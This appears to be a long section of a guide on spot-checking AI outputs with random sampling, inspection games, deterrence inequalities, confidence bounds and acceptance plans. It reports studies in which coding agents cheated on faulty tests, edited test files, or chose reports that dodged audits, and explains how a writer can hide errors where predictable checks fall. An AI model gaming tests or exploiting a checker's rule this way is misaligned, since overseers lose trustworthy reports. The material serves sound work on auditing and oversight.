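The risk-based plans above assume that the location of errors doesn't depend on how the checker chooses what to read. This assumption fails when the writer gains from undetected errors. A contractor who charges by the report can save days of work by inventing a few figures. A model trained on grades from spot checks gets a higher reward whenever a false answer passes. If such a writer can predict which parts the checker will read, the errors will tend to be in the other parts, and a clean sample is no evidence about those.

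Any predictable rule has this weakness, whether it is "read the first two pages", "read every tenth claim" or "read whatever the software flags". A random draw avoids it because even a writer who knows the rule can't predict which units will be picked.

### Equal harm: draw uniformly

Suppose a writer hides one false claim among N claims that would be equally harmful if false, and knows the probability that the checker will read each one. The writer's safest choice is to falsify the claim least likely to be read. If the checker reads n claims, the N probabilities add up to n, so their average is n/N and the lowest can't exceed n/N. No sampling plan can therefore guarantee more than an n/N chance of catching the error. A uniform random draw achieves this maximum because it gives every claim an n/N chance of being read.

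Game theorists call this a *minimax* plan, because it minimises the worst loss the other side can cause. The table applies the same standard to three of the earlier plans for checking 20 of the report's 200 claims, 20 of which the checker has marked as risky:

| Risky + other claims checked | Catches a lone error if the marks are good | Catches a lone error placed where checks are rarest |
|---|---|---|
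| Simple random sample | 10% | 10% |
| 12 + 8 (by risk) | 38% | 4.4% |
| 20 + 0 | 60% | 0% |

*Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (2024) notes that an inspection game becomes a form of hide-and-seek when each detector watches its own separate set of places. A checker who reads one claim at a time is playing this kind of game. The hider also has a best strategy, which is to place the error at random, with each claim equally likely to contain it. No plan for reading n of the N claims then catches the error more than n/N of the time.

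### Unequal harm: weight the draw

Errors in some units do more harm than errors in others. Let h_i be the harm if an error in unit i goes undetected, and p_i the probability that the checker reads unit i. The expected harm from an error in unit i is then h_i(1 − p_i). The writer can put an error in the unit where this value is largest, so the checker should choose the probabilities that make the largest value as small as possible.

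Call that largest value v. Keeping unit i at or below v requires h_i(1 − p_i) ≤ v, which rearranges to p_i ≥ 1 − v/h_i. If h_i is already below v, the unit needs no checks at all. Spending no more on each unit than it needs gives:

**p_i = max(0, 1 − v/h_i)**

A lower v takes more checks, so the checker lowers v until the probabilities add up to n. *GUARD* (2025), a collection of benchmark games for testing game-solving algorithms, uses probabilities of the same form for patrols that protect targets of different value.

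Suppose a derivation has ten steps, where an error in one step would do 10 units of harm and an error in any of the other nine would do 1. The checker has time for two checks and sets the probability of checking each step so that an error in any step has the same expected harm, v. The probability is then 1 − v/10 for the first kind of step and 1 − v for each of the other nine. The probabilities must add up to the number of checks, so (1 − v/10) + 9(1 − v) = 2, which gives v = 8/9.1, or about 0.88.

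| Plan for two checks | Chance of reading the harmful step | Chance of reading each other step | Worst expected undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| Derived probabilities | 91.2% | 12.1% | 0.88 |
| Harmful step always, plus one other at random | 100% | 11.1% | 0.89 |

The last plan is to read the few units that could do serious damage, then sample uniformly from the rest. It is almost as good and needs no algebra, so it is usually the sensible choice for a person checking one output by hand.

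The zero in the formula matters when checks are scarce. Suppose an error would do 10 units of harm in either of two steps and 1 unit in any of the other eight. If there is time for only one check, v is 5, and the checker should pick one of the two high-harm steps at random, with equal probability. This limits the damage, but because the other eight steps are never checked, the overall error rate can't be estimated.

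A checker can turn any probabilities between 0 and 1 into a real draw if they add up to no more than the number of checks, as *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) states for guards and targets. In the convenient method that *GUARD* uses, the checker shuffles the units and lays their probabilities end to end along a line, which runs from 0 to 2 in the example. The checker then picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and reads the two steps that lie at u and u + 1. If the harmful step comes first, it covers the line from 0 to 0.912. With u = 0.5, the checker reads that step and whichever one covers 1.5.

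The formula relies on the checker's estimates of harm. If a step marked as 1 could really do 10 units of harm, the derived plan leaves 8.8 units undetected there, slightly more than a uniform draw would. The formula also assumes the checker recognises every error. If a reading catches an error only 70% of the time, always reading the harmful step once still leaves 3 units of expected harm. Using both checks on that step lowers this to 0.9, if the two readings miss errors independently. The worst case is then an error in one of the unread steps, which would do 1 unit of harm.

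### When the writer can see the checks

Unlike a finished report, an agent that is still working might react to the checker if it can tell which of its actions someone has reviewed. Mathematicians studied this situation in the 1960s for arms control treaties, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013).

In a game that Melvin Dresher devised, an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The other side, the inspectee, may commit one violation and can count the inspector's visits. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the inspectee and a detected one costs b, the penalty factor. Define:

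**s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m**

The best plan for the inspector is then:

**probability of inspecting in the first period = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)**

**game value = −C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)**

The game value is the inspector's average result when both sides play as well as they can. For ten periods, two inspections and a penalty factor of 1, s(10, 2) = 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 and s(9, 1) = 1 + 9 = 10, so the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 10/56, or 17.9%. C(9, 2) is 36, so the game value is −36/56, or about −0.64.

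To see why 10/56 is right, compare the inspectee's options. A violation in the first period succeeds with probability 46/56 and fails with probability 10/56, for an average gain of 36/56. If the inspectee waits instead, there are two possibilities:

- With probability 10/56, one inspection remains for nine periods. The same formula gives the inspectee an average gain of 8/10.
- With probability 46/56, two inspections remain for nine periods, and the average gain is 28/46.

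Together these also come to 36/56, so the inspectee gains nothing by choosing the moment. In the second period, the inspector recalculates and inspects with probability 1/10 if it inspected in the first period, or 9/46 if it did not.

The inspector does worse when the inspectee can see the checks. If the inspectee could not see them, a uniform draw would catch the violation 20% of the time, and the inspectee's average gain would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 0.64. With no penalty (b = 0), visibility makes no difference. Every set of two periods is equally likely to be checked, and the violation succeeds 80% of the time, as in hide-and-seek.

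Von Stengel also extends the game to several violations with different rewards. The inspector's probabilities stay the same however many violations the inspectee intends, as long as each violation's penalty is proportional to its reward. This is useful because an inspector normally doesn't know whether an uninspected period contained a violation.

### Announcing the policy and keeping to it

The inspector does better by announcing the sampling probabilities and committing to them than by keeping them secret. Only the result of each draw has to stay hidden.

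In many real cases a detected violation is bad for both sides, because the inspector would have preferred compliance. Without a binding announcement, both sides then act unpredictably, and some violations occur. If the inspector announces the same probabilities and commits to them, the inspectee does no better by violating than by complying, and in von Stengel's solution it complies for as long as any inspections remain. If a detected violation in the ten-period game is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, the inspector's average loss is 0.89 without the commitment and 0.64 with it.

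The commitment to inspect has to be binding. Once the inspectee complies, each inspection looks like wasted effort, and an inspector who is free to skip it will be tempted to. If the inspectee expects this, they no longer have a reason to comply. Von Stengel's inspector therefore uses a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the inspectee can verify. For an AI report, the equivalent is a written rule such as "we check 20 claims from every report, drawn by a public random number", with no exceptions for a trusted writer or a busy week.

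The remaining loss of 0.64 arises because the inspector can run out of inspections. In 36 of 56 cases the inspector uses both inspections before the last period, and the inspectee can then violate safely. A checker who reviews an agent's actions as they happen can avoid this by giving each action an independent chance of review. No action is then certain to escape review, though the number of checks will vary.

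### When cheating stops paying

A check can prevent errors as well as find them. Let q be the probability that the check detects the cheating, F the penalty and G the gain from getting away with it. Cheating doesn't pay on average when:

**q × F > (1 − q) × G**

If the 200-claim report contains one false claim, a sample of 20 gives q = 10%, so the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. If the checker recognises only 70% of errors, q falls to 7% and the penalty must be more than 13 times the gain. A writer who plants ten false claims gains ten times as much, but a sample of 20 catches at least one of them 66% of the time, so a penalty just over five times the gain from one claim is enough. Small amounts of cheating are therefore harder to deter than large amounts, as well as harder to find.

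Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the corresponding rule for how often to inspect. With a gain l, a fine f and a probability λ that an inspection detects a violation, the violator breaks even at this inspection rate:

**inspection rate = l / (λ × (l + f))**

If the fine is four times the gain and λ is 70%, the inspector must inspect about 29% of the time, compared with 20% if detection were perfect.

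Losing future work may be a large penalty for a human contractor. Refusing to pay for a single bad report is a much weaker penalty, since the contractor may lose little more than they would have gained by cheating.

### Training on spot-checked grades

In training, developers set the penalty in the reward. The simplest policy, giving a detected cheat the same reward as an honest failure, makes F zero. Then, on a task the model can't do honestly, cheating has a higher expected reward than failing honestly unless the checks detect every cheat.

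*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) analyzes how the reward given to answers caught cheating affects GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose four of eight answers pass a weak test by cheating and get a reward of 1, while the other four fail and get 0. If an audit catches all four cheating answers and changes their rewards to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the audit changes their rewards to −1 instead, they are as far below the average as they were above it before the audit, and training pushes the model away from cheating.

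A reward of −1 makes the penalty equal to the gain, so with random audits, cheating would still beat honest failure unless the audits detected more than half of the cheats. The inequality suggests saving work by auditing rarely and punishing severely. A 2% audit rate with a penalty of 50 has the same expected penalty as a 20% rate with a penalty of 5.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this on a model with fewer than two billion parameters. A cheap automatic grader scored most answers in training, while a stronger grader audited a random share and fined those whose original score was much too high. AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before this training:

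| Audit probability | Fine multiplier | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with huge ones. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because, with rare, huge fines, a few fined answers dominate each training update. Developers who train on spot-checked grades therefore can't make up for too few checks by raising the penalty.

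The same study compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked an answer whenever two cheap graders disagreed by more than a fixed amount. Both did equally well per audit. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected (3.7%) had disagreement scores just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. This is consistent with training having begun to exploit a predictable rule, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

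Auditing only some answers can still work well. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained a very small model to replace digits in a sequence, using an automatic test that checked only the last two digits. Auditing every answer that passed the test brought the model to 97.2% correctness, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. Real tasks are much harder to audit than digit replacement, where the right answer is never in doubt.

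The auditor may need an incentive too, especially if it is an AI model that could become careless or collude with the model it audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the deterrence model to both and sets their rewards jointly.

### Do current models weigh the odds?

The deterrence inequality describes a writer who compares gains with risks. Some evidence suggests that current models often don't behave this way.

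Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave coding agents programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions:

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
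| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write code that treats the tests as special cases | 1 |

The plain instruction, which mentioned no reviewer or penalty, worked best, whereas a calculating writer would respond most to a threat of detection. In a further test, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but that one of its tools was not. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used that tool to cheat. The agents also disclosed the cheating in all 55 cases from the first main study and its pilot when Ghosh asked for a final report after the task, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to avoid detection. These results come from one company's models on short tasks. Ghosh also cautions that the data can't separate the effect of a reminder about the rules from that of expected detection.

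Models can follow an incentive when its payoffs are spelled out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. Under one rule, parts that a model rated as important were more likely to be checked, so an empty report, which said that nothing mattered, avoided checks altogether. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models overwhelmingly chose the empty report under this rule and the truthful one when checks didn't depend on the report. When the researchers only described the rule, the models adapted much less.

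Zhang and colleagues also simulated a perfectly calculating writer. Under the exploitable rule, it hid 36.9% of the influences. Reserving 10% of the checking budget for checks that ignored the report restored truthful reporting to about 98%. This supports keeping some uniform random checks in any risk-based plan, though the real models were much worse at calculating than the simulated writer.

Cheating can be common even when calculation is weak. *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the rates but didn't bring them to zero, and agents still cheated after saying they suspected their honesty was being tested. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several newer models.

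Training also doesn't require a model to calculate the odds. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a version of the inspection game in which people never work out the odds and instead copy whoever seems to be doing better. Violations spread when their average payoff is higher than that of compliance, so the break-even inspection rate is the same as when people calculate. Reinforcement learning is more like this copying than like a deliberate decision, because it strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

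Someone checking a single report therefore shouldn't count on deterrence, but a plain instruction not to cheat takes almost no effort and may help. A developer who grades millions of training answers should take the inequality into account. The uniform draw's n/N guarantee holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the writer's information or goals.

### Commit first, draw later

A random draw protects the checker only if the writer can't change the output after learning the result. The order of events should be:

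1. The writer hands over the complete output, with its sources and logs.
2. The checker stores a copy, or a cryptographic hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).
3. Only then does someone generate the random numbers that select the units.
4. The checker judges the selected units in the stored version.

If the two sides don't trust each other, they can agree to select the units using a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as a future lottery result. The writer can't predict it, and the checker can't secretly choose which units to read. A corrected version needs a new draw, because the writer knows which units the checker read the first time.

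For an agent, the log must also be kept where the agent can't access it. Ghosh used a signed record of every action, stored outside the agent's working environment. In three runs, this record showed edits to a test file that were no longer visible in the final files, so a checker who sampled only the finished work could not have found them.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a scientist who claims to have trained a neural network according to a published plan. Repeating the whole training run can't verify the claim, because two runs that both follow the plan end with different networks. But a short stretch of training gives nearly the same result each time if it starts from the same saved state and uses the same data. *SciCheck* therefore divides the run into segments of 50 training steps. The scientist records hashes of the saved states in a public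 ledger, a random draw then selects k segments, and a second scientist re-runs them and compares the results.

If a share s of the segments was never computed, the earlier formula for sampling with replacement gives the minimum chance of detecting the fabrication:

**1 − (1 − s)^k**

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with k = 10 on three kinds of small network:

| Share of run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed in tests |
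|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result was for an image-classifying network with 10% of its run fabricated, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, the draw missed every fabricated segment. The exact chance of that was 30% per run, so 21 misses in 45 runs is unlucky but not alarming for the worst of nine combinations of network and fabricated share. The other run passed for a reason the formula doesn't account for. The draw hit a segment that was 70% genuine, and the difference in the result was within the tolerance for normal computing variation. Raising k to 29 would bring the predicted detection rate to 95% when 10% of the run is fabricated.

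Three statistical detectors, given only the training statistics the scientist submitted, were barely better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones, so looking for suspicious runs was no substitute for checking runs at random.

The spot-check is much weaker against tampering with a single segment, which it would catch only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. The n/N limit applies here too, and doing better requires either far more checks or an output in a form that makes a single error show up in many places.

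Nguyen and colleagues also did not test the commitment itself. They did not build the ledger, and they fixed each draw at the start of the run instead of after the hashes. They say this makes no difference for the fabrications they tested, which ignored the draw. It would matter for a scientist who saw the draws one stage at a time, because after the last draw the rest of the run would be safe from checks, as in Dresher's game when the inspections run out. To fix this, they propose giving every segment an independent chance of selection.

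Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present a similar system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt an AI model that they aren't allowed to inspect. The company commits to hashes of intermediate results during training. The customer later picks blocks of the computation, and a protected area of the company's processors re-runs them without revealing the model. If the company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random detects the tampering about 65% of the time. Recording the evidence lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues recommend choosing blocks only after training ends, because the timing of earlier checks could reveal how the customer selects them.

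## What a sample shows about the error rate

Suppose a checker draws 60 of the report's 200 claims at random and finds 3 false. The *point estimate* for the report is the error rate in the sample, 3/60 or 5%, which means 10 false claims in 200. A different random sample would probably have given a different estimate, so the checker also needs a range.

### From a count to an interval

Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method for calculating a confidence interval for an error rate in 1934. The interval excludes rates that would make a count as high or as low as the observed one too unlikely. For 3 errors in a sample of 60, the 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%. If the true error rate were 1.0%, a sample of 60 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or more errors. If it were 13.9%, the sample would have the same chance of containing 3 or fewer.

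This calculation assumes an unlimited number of claims, but the report has only 200, and the checker has already checked 60 of them. The hypergeometric formula accounts for this and gives an interval of 3 to 25 false claims, or 1.5% to 12.5%. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, give a method that makes such intervals as short as possible on average, and free software to compute them.

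A rough calculation uses the standard error:

**standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]**

The fraction (N − n)/(N − 1) is the *finite-population correction*. In the example it lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points, and it reaches zero when the checker has read everything. It applies when estimating the error rate of this one report, but not that of the model that wrote it, because a checker who reads the whole report still hasn't read the model's other reports.

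The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, p is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, which would wrongly imply that 60 clean checks prove the report has no errors. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the sample, fails in the same way because every resample is also clean. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of AI evaluation and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case with fewer than 100 items. For right-or-wrong verdicts, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples.

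All these intervals assume a simple random sample. If the checker favoured risky claims, the calculation also needs the sampling weights, and if the checker sampled whole pages, it needs the design effect.

### When the sample is clean

After a clean sample, the useful figure is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence. If 9 of the report's 200 claims were false, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only 3.7% of the time. If 8 were false, it would include none of them 5.4% of the time. At 95% confidence, a checker who finds no errors in the sample can therefore rule out 9 or more false claims but not 8, so the upper bound is 4%.

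The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound on the error rate as 3/n after n clean checks. It comes from solving (1 − s)^n = 0.05 for the error rate s, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Bronder, for example, found no unsupported final claims in 512 responses from one model and reported an upper bound of 0.58%. The rule gives 3/512, or 0.59%.

For a short output the rule is too pessimistic, because it ignores the finite-population correction:

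| Clean checks, out of 200 claims | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 errors | 26 errors |
| 60 | 10 errors | 8 errors |
| 100 | 6 errors | 4 errors |
| 150 | 4 errors | 2 errors |
| 190 | 3 errors | 0 errors |

In the 1,000-action record, 60 clean checks leave room for 47 faulty actions, or 4.7%.

The 95% describes the sampling method, not this particular report. Whatever the true number of errors, at least 95% of random samples would give an upper bound at or above it. The probability that this report has 8 errors or fewer also depends on how accurate the model usually is, which the sample does not measure.

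### Acceptance plans

Often the checker has to decide whether to use the report or send it back. An acceptance plan fixes the decision in advance with two numbers: the sample size n and the *acceptance number* c, the largest number of errors in the sample that still lets the output pass. The chance that an output with K errors passes is:

**P(pass) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from 0 to c**

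The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against the number of errors. A reviewer who reads only a sample may reject a good output (the producer's risk) or pass a bad one (the consumer's risk). The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the usual limits as 5% for the first risk and 10% for the second.

Suppose the person who commissioned the 200-claim report considers 4 false claims acceptable and 20 unacceptable. The smallest plan that keeps both risks within the usual limits is to check 48 claims and pass the report if at most 2 are false. Its curve runs through these points:

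| False claims in the report | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 8 | 71% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 12 | 42% |
| 16 | 21% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 1% |

The plan separates good reports from bad ones, but it passes a report with 10 false claims about half the time. Sharper separation takes many more checks. For a batch of 500 parts, *Attribute Sampling Plans* works out a 51-check plan that nearly always passes batches with 5% defective and passes batches with 15% defective about a fifth of the time. Keeping the same risks when the bad batch has 8% defective instead of 15% takes 226 checks.

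A report with one or two false claims always passes under this plan, however harmful those claims are. Critical errors should therefore have their own acceptance number of zero, so that finding one fails the report. The chance of finding a single critical error is only 48 in 200.

Splitting the sample can save work. For a batch of 1,000, the size of the agent's record, the chapter gives a single plan of 134 checks that passes the batch if at most 3 units are faulty. A double plan gives nearly the same protection:

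1. Check 88 actions. Pass the record if at most 1 is faulty and fail it if 4 or more are.
2. If 2 or 3 are faulty, check another 88 and pass the record if the total is at most 4.

When 10 of the 1,000 actions are faulty, the double plan needs about 106 checks on average.

A sampling plan can also limit the average number of false claims that reach readers over many reports. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes inspectors who check every unit in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. Suppose a checker using the 48-claim plan reviewed every claim in rejected reports, never missed a false claim they checked, and corrected all the errors they found, including those in reports that pass. The reports would then reach readers with at most 4.8 false claims on average. That average is highest when the writer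 makes 9 errors per report. A less accurate writer has more reports rejected and repaired, so fewer errors get through.

### Correcting for the checker's own mistakes

The count of flagged claims includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If s is the true error rate, d the checker's sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the expected share of flagged claims is s × d + (1 − s) × f. Solving for s gives:

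**true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI judges. Suppose a checker with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 6 of 60 claims. The raw rate is 10%, but the corrected rate is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, which is about 15 false claims in the report instead of 20. With only 3 flags, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many. With fewer than 3, the formula gives a negative rate, which should be reported as zero.

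When someone rechecks every flag and removes the false alarms, f is 0, and the estimated error rate is the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity. Three confirmed errors in 60 then suggest an error rate of 7.1%, or about 14 false claims.

A clean sample also needs correcting for errors the checker misses. At 70% sensitivity, 60 clean checks are consistent with up to 12 errors, compared with 8 if the checker misses nothing. But the 70% is an estimate, and the earlier test with planted errors was consistent with a sensitivity as low as 48%, which would raise the limit to 18 errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval for the corrected estimate that allows for uncertainty in the judge's measured rates. Measuring the checker more precisely may help more than adding checks.

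### Why stopping when the result looks good is misleading

Suppose a checker wants to state with 95% confidence that the report has fewer than 10 false claims. Fifty-one checks with no errors are enough. If one false claim turns up, the checker might continue to 78 checks, where a total of one error would support the same statement. If a second turns up, 101 checks with a total of two errors would be enough, and if a third turns up, 121 checks with a total of three.

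Each of these four rules would be sound if the checker had chosen it in advance and used no other. A report with exactly 10 false claims would then pass at most 5% of the time. But a checker who moves from one rule to the next gives that report four chances to pass, and it passes 11% of the time. The interval's stated confidence level no longer holds, because the checker stopped when the sample happened to look most favourable.

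Stopping early to reject a report causes no such problem if a single critical error is enough to reject it. The double plan above is also sound, because its formula already accounts for the second sample.

A *confidence sequence* lets the checker reassess the error rate after checking each claim and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give one that suits a report with a fixed number of claims. The checker first spreads some initial weight over the possible numbers of errors, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each check. The checker rules out a number once its weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. The chance of ever ruling out the true number of errors is at most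 5% for any initial weights chosen before seeing the data.

With equal initial weights, the rule simplifies. After n checks with x errors, keep every K for which:

**P(exactly x errors in n checks, if the report has K) > 0.05 / (n + 1)**

After 60 clean checks, the threshold is 0.05/61, or 0.08%, which gives an upper bound of 18 errors. With a sample size fixed in advance, the bound would be 8, which this method reaches only after 113 clean checks. A checker with good reason to expect few errors can reduce the difference by giving low error counts more initial weight. The difference is also smaller in other settings. The intervals in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

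For one report, fixing the sample size is usually simpler and takes less effort. Confidence sequences are more useful when each check takes a lot of work and the evidence may become clear early, as in the financial audits described earlier. Developers comparing a new version of a model with the old one are in a similar position. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) offers a test that lets them stop labelling as soon as the evidence is conclusive.

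### LongEval: judging half of a summary

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of partial checking on long AI texts, first surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of them, nobody judged any long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers that the survey counts as using human judges, 37 asked them to judge each summary as a whole, and only 6 asked about smaller parts.

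Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by the AI systems of the time. Three people rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. Three people also judged each clause as faithful or not, and a summary's score was the share of its clauses judged faithful. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-level scores. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so the advantage of clause-level scoring was its precision.

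To see how much work they could save, the researchers recalculated the scores from a random part of the clause judgements. With half the clauses, about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries kept the order they had under the full scores. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

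This is good evidence that half the judgements can reproduce a ranking, but weaker evidence that it is enough for one person to read half a document. Each annotator received a different random half, so three annotators would together cover about 88% of the clauses. The full scores also include the judgements used in the partial scores, which raises the correlation.

Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may fail to identify problems in summaries with very few errors. This did not concern them in 2023, because the systems they tested made many errors. Whether it matters now depends on the system. In *SeSE* (2025), 28% of the claims in long answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% of those by Gemini-3-Flash were false, and half-sampling should still rank such answers well. But errors were rare in the investment memos that Luo and colleagues studied. If one 50-claim memo has a single false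 claim and another has none, a reader who checks half of each will give both a perfect score half the time. No one seems to have published a repeat of the half-sampling test on newer, more accurate systems.

### Adding AI verdicts on every unit

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects AI verdicts on all the units with human verdicts on a random sample. It is the active-inference method from earlier with an equal chance of selection for every unit, so the formula simplifies to:

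**error rate = AI rate on all units + (human rate − AI rate) on the sampled units**

Suppose an AI checker flags 14 of the 200 claims, or 7%. A person checks a random 60 of the claims and finds 5 false. The AI checker had flagged 4 of those 60, 3 of them correctly. The estimated error rate is 7% + (5 − 4)/60, or 8.7%. Its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the human verdicts alone. A person working without the AI checker would need about 79 checks to reach the same precision.

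The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between AI and human verdicts. (This ρ is different from the intraclass correlation.) When the N units with AI verdicts are themselves a sample of a model's work, n human verdicts are worth as many as:

**n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]**

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that at ρ² = 0.7, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. More AI ratings would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number, the same precision would require 60 human ratings. The formula requires an estimate of ρ² from earlier data, and if that estimate is too high, the sample will include too few human ratings.

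In Arawjo's simulations, human labels combined with an AI judge's were as informative as about 1.5 times as many human labels alone at ρ² = 0.4, and 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Below 0.2, the AI judge was not worth using. Some judgements fall below that threshold. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ² of only about 0.13 if people chose each side about equally often.

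The correction is necessary even when agreement is high. In some of Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong scores, AI and human verdicts had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, usually described as almost perfect. Tests on the uncorrected AI verdicts still found nonexistent differences about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The AI judge's errors were spread unevenly between the systems it compared, and a large sample makes a small bias look like a real difference.

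Prediction-powered inference can understate uncertainty when a report is accurate. If a person and the AI checker agree on all 60 claims sampled from a report of 200, the correction is zero and so is its apparent uncertainty. But the same arithmetic as for a clean sample still leaves room for 8 disagreements among the unsampled claims. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the sample, one in each direction, and disclosing them. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system being compared and keeping them separate from any examples used to tune the AI judge.

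### Three uses that need different samples

A sample that works for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. Suppose someone has time for 400 checks.

Two systems being ranked should get the same tasks, so that a hard task lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the comparison. With too few tasks, the ranking can still be wrong. Arawjo ran eight versions of a prompt on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets and picked the version with the highest score. In 43% of the draws, that version was not the best one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) suggests judging a ranking study by whether repeating it would produce the same ranking. A checker's bias does little harm to a ranking if it affects both systems equally, but a checker that prefers long answers will favour the wordier system.

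Anyone estimating a model's error rate should draw many tasks of the kind the model will face and check a few claims in each, for example four claims in each of 100 reports. The result applies only to similar tasks and prompts. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), one model's hallucination rate fell from 83.6% to 12.3% when the prompt also asked for a particular length.

Someone who wants to certify one document should sample claims from that document. Checking four claims in each of 100 reports may give a good estimate of the model's error rate, but if one of those reports has 200 claims and a single error, its four checks have only a 2% chance of including that error. The same 400 checks could instead cover every claim in that report twice.

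### How to report a spot-check

The reader of the result needs the size of the output, the number of units checked, how the checker chose them, the number of errors, the bound or interval, and the checker's sensitivity. For a clean sample, one sentence can hold all of this:

> We fixed the sample size in advance, checked a simple random sample of 60 of the report's 200 claims, and found no errors. If our checker catches 70% of errors, then at 95% confidence the report contains at most 12 false claims, any of which could be critical.

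If the sample contains errors, a point estimate and interval replace the upper bound, as in "We found 3 false claims, which suggests about 10 in the whole report (95% interval 3 to 25). This doesn't account for errors our checker missed." If the estimate uses AI verdicts, Arawjo's checklist also includes the AI judge's exact version and prompt, its correlation with the human verdicts, and the correction method.

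## Accurate parts and an invalid whole

A proof needs every step to hold, so a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance that the whole proof is invalid.

### From step accuracy to whole-output validity

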